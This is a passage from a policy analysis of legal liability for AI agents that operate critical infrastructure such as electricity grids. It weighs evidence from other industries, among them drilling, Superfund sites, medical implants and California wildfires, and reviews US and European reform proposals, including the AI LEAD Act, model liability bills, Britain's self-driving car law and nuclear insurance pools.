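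Another concern is that liability will lead firms to test and record less. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts admit a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew. An integrator that finds a fault in testing and sells the agent anyway has created evidence against itself, so a cynical lawyer might advise it not to look. One response is to penalize missing records, as courts do when they draw inferences against a firm that should have kept them. *Acting with AI* (2026) would go further and use the log of what the user and the agent did as the main evidence for dividing fault. Penalizing missing records works well for logs but less well for tests, because everyone knows that the agent ran and that a log should exist, while a claimant may never learn which tests the integrator chose not to run. A regulator can do more about skipped tests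 by requiring particular ones.

Negligence can also encourage paperwork at the expense of engineering, because firms get credit only for care that a court can see. The distributor can prove that its staff attended a training course much more easily than it can prove that an engineer thought carefully about whether the network diagram looked right. Shavell shows that firms may also take too much visible care if they fear that a court will misjudge it. Under strict liability, training benefits the firm only if it prevents accidents, which should shift spending back to engineering. But this incentive applies only to losses the firm has to pay for, and the distributor pays for less than a quarter of the losses.

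Heavier liability might also make firms give up useful automation. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages firms from doing things that benefit society. The danger is greatest when most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an agent saves the distributor €200,000 a year and saves local businesses another €500,000 by ending ordinary power cuts sooner. With the check and full strict liability, the agent costs the distributor €386,000 a year, which is more than the distributor saves. The distributor switches it off, and society loses a net benefit of €314,000 a year. A bonus for shorter power cuts could fix this by paying the distributor for some of what the businesses gain. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complying with a safety standard should sometimes fully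 shield a firm from lawsuits, but that is risky if the regulator knows too little about agents to write a good standard. Liability ought to discourage some agents, such as the one that saved €300,000 in staff costs but left society €86,000 worse off.

Finally, firms might move risky work into companies with few assets. An integrator could sell its grid agent through a subsidiary that owns only €100,000 and a licence to the software. If the subsidiary owed victims €11.8m, they would collect less than 1% of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a limited-liability company for AI agents, called an "A-corp", which looks similar. The paper argues that existing law would still hold the owners liable in many cases where a person could have prevented the harm, and that where prevention was impracticable, making the owners pay would have no deterrent effect.

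The second part of that defence leaves out the choice of whether to use the agent at all. An owner who could not have prevented a mistake could still have given the agent less to do, and has more reason to do so if its mistakes are expensive. *How to Count AIs* accepts that experience may show a need for owners to pay more. In the meantime, a distributor can protect itself by requiring a guarantee from the integrator's parent company, but the injured resident cannot do the same without a contract.

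## Evidence from other industries on liability and safety

Oil and gas drilling in Texas has provided a good test of whether firms take more care once they can no longer use bankruptcy to escape their liabilities. Many producers were very small, and around 2000 about three-fifths of them earned less than $250,000 a year. A producer that polluted groundwater or ran out of money before plugging its old wells could go bankrupt and leave the cost to others.

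### Insurance for Texas drillers

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based the price on each producer's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences, starting in March 2002. Because the state regulator assigned the renewal months, Boomhower, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), could compare the output of producers that already needed cover with that of similar producers that did not yet need it. For pollution and accidents, he compared the years before and after the change.

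| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Unplugged wells left behind by departing producers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active rig | Down 69% |

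Large producers broke the water rules about as often as before. This fits the theory, because they could already pay for their accidents, so the law changed little for them. Some small producers became more careful, but many cut production, and those with the worst records tended to leave. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production.

The blowout figure is the least certain because blowouts are rare and, according to Boomhower's online appendix, the records were hard to match to individual producers. The fall is 51% with neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

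### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

Shielding firms from liability seems to have the opposite effect. Under the US Superfund law, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43m per site on the national priority list. Before 1998, some federal courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A parent now generally pays only if it ran the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud.

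The ruling made no difference in regions whose courts already took the narrower view, so Akey and Appel (2020) used plants there as a comparison group in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Their data cover 1994 to 2003 and include 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Their output did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from weaker prevention rather than higher production.

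The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay. However, the plants reported their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground releases, so the result depends on a minority of plants.

These findings suggest that the integrator with a €100,000 subsidiary is a realistic danger. A firm can also sell a risky asset to an unrelated company with less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) shows that low-revenue US wells are especially likely to be transferred to lower-revenue firms. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their owners are less likely to plug them. A rule that only made parent companies liable for their subsidiaries would not cover such sales.

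### Joint liability and childbirth

Joint and several liability may let a careless defendant rely on a richer one to pay. Many US states have restricted it, typically to defendants who were at least 50% to blame. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied how such reforms affected births between 1989 and 2001. They expected doctors to take more care, because doctors' liability would depend more on their own mistakes and less on other people's.

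In states that restricted the rule, caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as breech births, did not change, so a general improvement in mothers' health probably does not explain the drop in preventable ones. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which lower a doctor's liability, raised caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Neither reform affected the scores that hospitals use to assess newborns.

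Later research supports the finding about complications better than the one about caesareans. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, count six results showing that restricting joint liability improved the quality of obstetric care, three showing no effect and none showing harm. The effect of these restrictions on caesareans is mixed, and most studies of damage caps find no change in birth complications. They also warn that few studies address a recently recognised bias that arises when states adopt reforms in different years.

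Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, link the same reform to fewer accidental deaths. But their theoretical model shows that the best rule depends on whether a court can observe how much care each party took and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm.

Both conditions may be hard to meet with AI agents. A hospital's records usually show what the doctor did, but the firms involved in the breaker error might never establish whose mistake caused it. Most doctors also carry insurance, whereas the integrator might be bankrupt. In that case, limiting each firm to its own share would cost the injured resident €90,000 and would not make the integrator any more careful.

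### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, argued in 1990 that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held back innovation. In 1993, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a comparison of large US manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research spending. They found that liability reduced research spending only at very high costs. At average costs, it raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, apparently because firms looked for safer designs. They compared different firms at roughly the same time, so part of the link could exist because firms that do a lot of research also make riskier products.

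Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, describe a case in which liability badly disrupted the supply of materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Because implant makers were a small market for these large suppliers, many stopped selling to them.

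Galasso and Luo found that after lawsuits over jaw and breast implants, patents for other implants, such as heart valves, fell by 36% relative to patents for non-implant medical devices. Foreign implant makers, which had easier access to other suppliers, were less affected. Innovation in the polymers used in implants did not decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The researchers estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not weigh this against the injuries that fewer new implants might have avoided.

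An AI developer's position looks similar to DuPont's. In the wrong-breaker case, the developer earns €80,000 a year from the integrator, so paying the resident and the householders €0.8m for a defective model would equal ten years of that income. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where large suppliers might withdraw, because the harms are hard to predict and many downstream firms are small enough to go bankrupt.

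Lawsuits against the maker of a product seem to do less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and other types of device were unaffected. Devices that firms introduced during or after the lawsuits also caused fewer deaths and serious injuries.

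According to the same research, the US medical regulator kept reports on about 100 types of device in an unpublished database for 20 years, and the availability of public reports substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. Public reports about AI agents would help victims in the same way, but they would also give operators a reason to report as little as the law allows.

### Wildfire liability in California

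California's wildfire liability rule for electricity companies is the closest precedent for heavy liability in critical infrastructure. If a company's equipment starts a wildfire, the company must pay for the property damage even if it took reasonable care. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways from the California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report* describes this as strict liability. The rule comes from the state constitution, which requires compensation when a public project damages private property. A court extended it to private utilities in 1999, reasoning that they can spread the cost across their customers. Anyone claiming for injury or death must still prove fault.

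The rule was therefore in force well before the wildfires of 2017 and 2018, and it did not prevent them. Equipment belonging to PG&E, the state's largest utility, started many of them, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E faced about $30 billion in wildfire liabilities and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It set up a $13.5 billion trust for individual victims and funded half of it with its own shares. By 2024 the trust was paying only about 70% of each approved claim, so even a utility serving some 16 million people was judgment-proof.

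California responded in July 2019 with AB 1054, a law that created a $21 billion fund to help utilities pay claims. Shareholders and customers each provide about half. If the regulator finds that a utility acted imprudently, the utility must repay the fund, but its repayments over three years are capped at 20% of the shareholders' investment in its network. To qualify for the cap, a utility needs a safety certificate, which depends partly on having an approved plan for preventing fires. The cap does not apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety. The fund makes victims more likely to be paid, but like any insurance it also reduces how much a careless utility can lose.

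After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 threatened to exhaust the fund, the state closed it to fires that started after 19 September 2025 (California Catastrophe Response Council, *Catastrophe Response Council Meeting Materials*, 2026). A new $18 billion account covers later fires. Shareholders and customers will again each pay half, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

That may still be too little. *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that a study by the fund's administrator estimated the state would need about $36 billion for a fund with a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. The administrator left politicians to decide who should pay, according to *Wildfire report ups pressure on California to overhaul insurance, utilities* (von Kaenel, 2026).

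### More safety spending and deliberate power cuts

California's three largest private utilities were spending $9 billion a year on fire prevention by early 2025, almost double the 2020 figure (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025, *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector*). Liability was surely one reason for the increase, but the state had also begun to require prevention plans, and a federal judge was supervising PG&E after its conviction over a gas explosion.

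Customers pay for much of this. NTD's *California Wildfires Drive Up Monthly Utility Bills, Report Says* (2026) puts wildfire costs at an average of $41 a month for a PG&E customer.

Utilities can also take the cheaper precaution of switching the power off, but customers then bear the losses. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses in a single event because strong winds might have brought down its lines. A group of customers sued for $2.5 billion, arguing that the cuts were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its network. In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because the case would interfere with the state regulator's authority over such power cuts.

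A utility therefore pays for the houses that burn if it leaves a line on, but pays little to the customers who lose power if it turns the line off. Suppose that leaving the power on during a windy day carries a 0.1% chance of a fire that would cost the utility $1 billion, for an expected loss of $1 million. If a power cut would cost customers $5 million, society is better off with the power on, but a utility that counts only its own losses will turn it off. The case for cutting power is stronger if the fire could kill people, and some of the power cuts may well have prevented another fire like the one that destroyed Paradise, California.

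An AI agent could make the same choice thousands of times a year. If the distributor set its agent to minimise the distributor's own liability, the agent would protect residents from injury and equipment from damage, but would cut off the bakery whenever in doubt.

### Burying power lines or switching them off faster

PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, which could cost its customers up to $60 billion. It has also found a much cheaper precaution against fires. Fires that started when a branch or tree touched a wire in a high-risk area accounted for 98% of the land burned by fires from its local lines. On dangerous days, PG&E now makes its existing protective equipment more sensitive, so it cuts the power very quickly after this kind of contact. The company tried these "fast-trip" settings on about half of its high-risk area in 2021 and extended them to the rest in 2022.

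Warner and colleagues compared the precautions used on 767 circuits, which include 25,000 miles of overhead line in high-risk areas. They trained a machine-learning model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate the risk each circuit would have had on each day without the new precautions. This let them compare circuits and days that were about equally dangerous but had different protection.

| Precaution | Estimated reduction in ignitions on high-risk days | Range of uncertainty |
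|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% | 67–90% |
| Clearing all vegetation within 12 feet of a line | 48% | 3–73% |
| Burying the line | 100% (assumed) | Not estimated |

Without any of PG&E's precautions, vegetation would have started 4.5 times as many fires in 2022 and 2023. The fast-trip settings accounted for 80% of the reduction. They also prevented damage to buildings far more cheaply than burying lines or clearing more trees, even after the researchers included the cost of the extra power cuts.

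PG&E expected burying line to cost $2.8m a mile by 2026. The average circuit in the study has about 33 miles of high-risk line, so burying all of it would cost roughly $91m. Such a circuit starts a fire about once every three years, and only one fire in 22 spreads beyond ten acres. If the fast-trip settings already prevent 82% of ignitions on the dangerous days, burying the line can prevent only the remaining 18%, so preventing each ignition this way costs more than five times as much as it would without those settings.

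The estimates leave out deaths, smoke and harm to nature, and buried lines also have fewer storm outages. For the few lines most likely to start a deadly fire, burying may still be worth the money. The fast-trip result compares earlier years with later ones, so some of the improvement could have other causes.

Even so, liability for every burnt house should lead a utility to prefer the cheaper protection, but PG&E had a reason to do otherwise because utilities earn a return on equipment they own. At an assumed 7%, burying a mile of line would bring its shareholders and lenders $196,000 in the first year, while changing a setting brings them almost nothing. The 2025 law that created the new account is meant to correct this. It stops the utilities from profiting on $6 billion of fire prevention work, according to CalMatters' *Add $18 billion to California wildfire recovery fund*. Utilities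 must also estimate what each plan costs per avoided ignition, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Enacts New Electric Transmission Financing Programs* (2025) notes.

PG&E wasted money on tree clearing in another way. Inspectors found that the company had not started with its most dangerous circuits. Heavy liability made it spend more, but a regulator still had to check where the money went.

### Cybersecurity budgets under NIS2

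The same question about where money goes arises with NIS2 in Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 1,350 organisations in critical sectors for its *NIS Investments* report of November 2024. Median spending on information security doubled from €0.7m in 2022 to €1.4m in 2023, and security's share of IT budgets rose from 7.1% to 9%. But the share of IT staff who worked on security fell from 11.9% to 11.1% over the same period, and 89% of the organisations expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS2.

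Those budgets date from before October 2024, when member states had to start applying the directive, so at most they show firms preparing for it. Firms also had other reasons to spend more, including the growing number of attacks, and part of the increase could be due to a change in the mix of organisations that answered the survey.

Spending is also a poor measure of security. A distributor could double its budget by buying monitoring software and still leave its agent with access to every breaker. Removing the access the agent does not need would cost almost nothing, so it would not show up in a survey of spending. A more useful survey would measure how many breakers the agent can operate without a second check, or how often it acted on false readings in a simulation.

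### How AI companies have responded to lawsuits and incidents

The clearest examples of AI developers changing their products after lawsuits involve chatbots. In November 2025, Character Technologies, the defendant in the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a week after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death.

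The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but both companies were also under other pressure. Newspapers had covered the deaths widely, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Liability may have contributed to each change without being enough to cause it alone.

Amazon decided to require peer review after the AWS outage, although by its own account no customer had inquired about the interruption. A company that depends on its own software has good reasons to fix it even if nobody sues, so attributing every new safeguard to liability would overstate the effect of liability.

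Insurance could produce clearer evidence, because an insurer can require a particular control before it agrees to cover an agent. But careful firms may be the most willing to apply for such cover. To separate the effect of the control from the effect of the firm's own care, a researcher would have to compare the same firm's agents before and after the insurer set its conditions, or find a rule that, like Texas's, forced careless firms to insure as well.

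### Which findings carry over to AI agents

The evidence on ability to pay probably carries over best to AI, because bankruptcy protects a software company much as it protects an oil producer. Compulsory insurance might work less well, because insurers in Texas could look up a producer's safety record, while an insurer of grid agents has little accident history to consult. It might charge every small integrator a high premium, which would drive out careful firms along with careless ones.

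Suppliers' withdrawal from the implant market is a less reliable guide. Implant makers could not easily replace DuPont's polymer, but an integrator whose AI developer forbade use on the grid could switch to a model with freely downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw once people have copied it. The integrator might then build agents on a weaker model and have no developer from which to recover losses.

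Another difference is that oil wells and power lines last for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. A judgment that arrives years after an accident can still change how owners run a well or a power line. But if a lawsuit over an AI agent took seven years, as the medical device cases did on average, the model involved would probably be out of use long before the ruling. Liability could still influence how the developer tests its next model, but it would do little to correct a particular flaw in time.

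Researchers also need accidents they can count. Boomhower had records of abandoned wells and rule violations, and PG&E had to report thousands of ignitions, most of which burned very little. For grid agents, the equivalent would be near misses, which NIS2 does not require operators to report.

Some EU member states are adopting the new EU product liability rules later than others, which might provide a natural experiment. But an integrator is likely to sell the same agent throughout the EU, so stricter liability in Germany could make the agent safer in Austria too. Comparing the two countries would then show no difference even if the rules had worked.

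## Proposals to reallocate responsibility

When the developer's model causes the wrong-breaker outage, the developer pays €80,000 and local businesses bear €9.0m. Most reform proposals would change how much the developer pays, but only a few would change how much local businesses bear. Some would make developers pay more, while others would protect developers that disclose enough about their models. Drafts in the US Senate would create a federal duty of care and override state law. The rules for self-driving cars and nuclear power instead name one responsible firm in advance. Congress had passed none of the American bills by early December 2026.

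### Making developers liable

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would let victims sue the developer of an AI system in federal court for careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect. Developers would be strictly liable for dangerous defects. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind.

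The bill's definition of "developer" covers anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, so it includes both the integrator and the firm that trained the model. The distributor is a deployer, which is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request if the developer is a party and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed, and may then try to recover the money.

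This rule would give the distributor a strong reason to check its supplier's finances. If the integrator has €4m and faces an €11.8m claim, the distributor stays in the case and may have to pay for the integrator's defect, which would help with the judgment-proof problem. But the bill refers to "the developer" as if there were only one, so the distributor might seek dismissal on the ground that the model's developer is also a defendant and can pay.

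The main objection is that a careless operator could be dismissed from the case. Supplying an out-of-date diagram, for example, is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. The bill overrides state law only where they conflict, so the resident could probably still sue the distributor for negligence under state law. The distributor would argue that such a claim conflicts with the dismissal rule, and courts might take years to decide.

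The bill could also help the bakery, because it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm. However, it lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, and elsewhere it distinguishes individuals from corporations. A baker trading under her own name would seem to have a claim, but an incorporated factory might not.

Several Republicans worry that stricter rules would help China overtake the US, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's sponsors respond that companies could keep innovating but would be accountable for their choices. Evidence from medical devices gives the sponsors some support, since lawsuits against device makers delayed new products of the same type but did not stop them permanently.

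Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that third parties could sue more easily, which would help bystanders such as the injured resident. Strict liability may require a statute. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

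Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main US hacking law. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Hawley argued for developer liability with the example of agents that "shut down a bank so that folks can't get their money".

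The Hawley-Murphy bill would not cover the wrong-breaker outage or the bank's €20m of misdirected payments, because both companies had authorised their agents to act on those systems. The bill could apply if the distributor's agent broke into a neighbouring utility's network to finish its job. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed going further at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

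### Cancelling contracts that protect developers

Making a developer liable achieves little if its customers have agreed to reimburse it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills in July 2026 that would void such agreements. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is meant for state legislatures. It would classify the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and void any promise by a customer to cover a developer's liability under the act.

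The integrator might then no longer have to reimburse the developer for the resident's €0.3m. It could also ask a court to make the developer contribute according to the developer's share of the cause. If the court assigned the developer half of the €0.8m owed to the resident and the householders, the developer would pay €0.4m, unless its €80,000 cap applied. The model bill may also cancel the cap, but the relevant clause is ambiguous and might cover only terms about which court and which law apply.

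Two other provisions would help victims of an agent's mistake. A developer could not defend a model against a claim of defect by citing an override that people cannot use under realistic conditions, such as one that gives an employee four seconds to react. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw inferences against a developer that failed to produce them.

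Like Haykel, the institute argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm. It adds that developers use contracts to pass liability to firms that can't fix the model, which fairly describes the integrator's position. The clearest objection is that developers might forbid the use of their models on the grid, as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers. The model bill limits this risk, because a developer would be liable only for a defective AI model, and not if a customer had altered it in a way the developer could not have foreseen.

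The second model bill would go much further. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, with no need to prove a defect, for developers whose models cause a catastrophe. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". Deployers and integrators would be exempt from this liability but could still be sued for negligence under existing law.

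It is unclear whether a five-hour outage for 60,000 customers would count as significant disruption. If it did, the developer could owe damages for an outage caused mainly by the distributor's out-of-date diagram. Holding the developer liable would be hard to defend when only one town loses power. It would make much more sense if a flaw in the model caused agents at 100 distributors to fail at the same time, because only the developer can correct the flaw for all of them.

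### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it has, so damages for a catastrophe may go partly unpaid. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting part of that shortfall in advance. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate, a court would add punitive damages for that risk, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

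A simple version of the calculation is

punitive damages per accident = *p* × (*H* − *A*) ÷ *n*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, *A* is what the developer could pay, and *n* is the number of smaller accidents expected each year from the same weakness.

Suppose a weakness in the model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a national blackout that would cost €500bn, and the developer could pay at most €20bn. The expected harm it could not pay for is €480m a year. If the same weakness causes four local outages a year, the court would divide that sum among them, adding €120m to the damages for each. The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before a national blackout, while a lawsuit could still influence its decisions.

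Courts would struggle to estimate *p*. If the true chance were 0.01%, the right figure would be €12m, and no court has the data to distinguish these cases. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the victims of a local outage could recover only €0.8m, €120m would be 150 times their compensation. Supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a much larger ratio partly because of the harm the defendant might have done. However, in 2007 the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, so Weil's proposal would face a serious constitutional challenge. English courts award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, and German law does not provide for them.

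Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which avoids the constitutional problem. An insurer would still have to estimate *p*, but it could change its estimate every year and would lose money if it guessed badly.

### Limits on liability in exchange for disclosure

Other bills would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they published information about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. The developer would have to publish the model's specification and a description of its abilities and limits, and keep both current. NBC News notes that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

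Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give. This works best when they have the time and training to judge the AI's answers. A doctor who knows where a model tends to fail can check its answers in those areas more carefully.

The argument is much weaker for an agent that acts before anyone reviews its decision. The RISE Act would probably not cover the distributor's agent anyway, because a control-room employee is not normally a licensed professional serving a client. It would probably not cover the bank's payments agent either. If Congress extended the protection to control rooms, the resident could not sue the supplier of a defective agent, and would recover nothing if the distributor had been careful.

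OpenAI backed a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, resulting from a weapon of mass destruction or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and transparency reports. OpenAI presented the bill as a way to reduce serious risks without a patchwork of state rules.

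The bill would have removed a large financial threat to developers in return for documents that are fairly cheap to produce. A supporter could add that removing liability costs victims less than it seems to, since no company can fully pay for such a disaster, but a developer that could lose €20bn still has a great deal at stake. The bill would not have protected anyone from liability in the wrong-breaker case, because the outage was too small and an honest switching error is not a crime.

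Illinois chose a different law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable models, to undergo yearly independent audits of their safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law shows that a legislature can obtain information from developers without offering them immunity. The policy writer Dean Ball also keeps ordinary common-law liability in his model federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which adds transparency duties and offers developers a three-year pause in state AI regulation.

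### A federal duty of care that overrides state law

Ball's pause is one version of replacing state AI laws with a national rule, an idea that has divided Congress. In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and that nobody had published its text.

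The best argument for this approach is that a government tester could find a flaw before 100 distributors depended on the model, whereas a court would see it only after an accident. A single rule would also be easier for developers to follow than 50. But Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats, and tests for those threats might not reveal that a model is bad at reading network diagrams.

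Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would have more effect on ordinary accidents. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers and deployers would have to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The distributor would therefore owe a federal duty when using the agent, though it probably already owes much the same duty under state law. The draft would override certain state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections.

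Opponents fear that a national rule would take away more protection than it adds. The risk depends on the wording. A rule that overrides only AI-specific state laws would leave ordinary negligence claims alone, but it could remove California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It could also prevent states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan co-wrote an earlier draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would face audits, incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress could avoid much of the problem by stating that the rule preserves the right to sue.

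### One responsible firm for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the car driving safely and legally. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and giving them false safety information is a crime. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

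Under an earlier statute, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or a software update caused the crash.

A similar rule would help the injured resident, who would otherwise need experts to reconstruct the agent's decision. For a grid agent, the integrator seems the natural choice for the role because it designs the complete system and can test it. Cars of the same model mostly drive on similar roads, but every distributor's network is different, so a regulator would have to authorise the agent for a particular network, and perhaps only for certain breakers. Because the integrator does not maintain the network diagram, the distributor would then need a duty to keep it accurate.

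The financial test could exclude many small integrators, including some with good products. Large distributors might act as the named party themselves and buy the technical work from suppliers. In payments, the bank is already close to being the named party because it must refund a customer if the bank's agent misdirects the customer's correct order. The rule would add more where a customer's own agent supplies the wrong account number. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for such errors as an open question under S. 5051, a Senate bill on consumer agents.

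### Nuclear law and pooled losses

Nuclear law combines liability for a named party with compulsory insurance and a shared fund. In most countries with nuclear power, the plant's operator, not its suppliers, is liable for an accident, whether or not it was at fault. In the US, victims can sue other firms too, but the operator's coverage pays for whoever is liable. Congress passed the US law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, partly because reactor makers would not risk bankruptcy over an accident at a customer's plant, and has extended it until the end of 2065.

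| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500m for each site |
| Second | All operators of large reactors | Up to about $166m for each reactor, including a 5% surcharge |
| Above both | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed sum |

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers total roughly $16bn. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, in yearly instalments, and have never had to do so. Insurers paid about $71m after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, all from the first layer.

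Critics object that the liability limit is a hidden subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it, and that protected suppliers have less reason to be careful. The nuclear industry's best reply is that sharing liability gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, operators founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants. Shared liability was probably not their only reason, since another accident would also have damaged them all politically.

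For grid agents, the distributor would be equivalent to the plant operator. Suppose 100 distributors each buy €5m of insurance and promise up to €3m for an accident at any member, and the scheme covers lost trade. The wrong-breaker outage costs other people €9.8m. The insurer pays €5.0m, and the members pay the remaining €4.8m, or €48,000 each.

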